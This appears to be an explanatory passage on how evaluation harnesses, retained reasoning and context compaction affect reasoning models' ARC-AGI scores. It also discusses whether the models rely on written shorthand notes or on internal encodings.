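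| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Within the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

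The weights are the same in every row, so what the model keeps in its context can matter more than how hard it reasons at each step. Retained private reasoning is probably not the whole cause of the gap between the harnesses. The gap is second widest, at 61.5 points, when the setting is "none". If the model writes no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to retain, and the adapter's handling of the rest of the conversation must account for most of the gap there.

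OpenAI tested how changing the harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The official July harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to interpret the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI published no score for either change alone. It also has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way.

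These comparisons support the view that reasoning models depend on the text they accumulate, but they can't separate the effect of written notes from the effect of new encodings. When a harness discards earlier reasoning, the model loses both the notes and the material it would use to rebuild its encoding of the game's objects, and either loss could lower the score.

ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it in its notes to record where objects were, which mechanisms controlled them and which moves had to come next. One note gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, direction and carried items. Such notes are consistent with the idea that the model bypasses its hidden encodings by writing the structure down. But the Standard harness forces a model to rely on notes, and outsiders can't see whether Astra also forms stable encodings of the same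 objects.

Researchers could fill this gap with open-weight models by tracking how a model encodes a colour or shape as it works out what that colour or shape does. Little, if any, published work does this for ARC-AGI puzzles. The rise in scores is therefore strong evidence that models handle unfamiliar rules much better than a year ago, but it provides almost no evidence about the role of re-encoding in that improvement.
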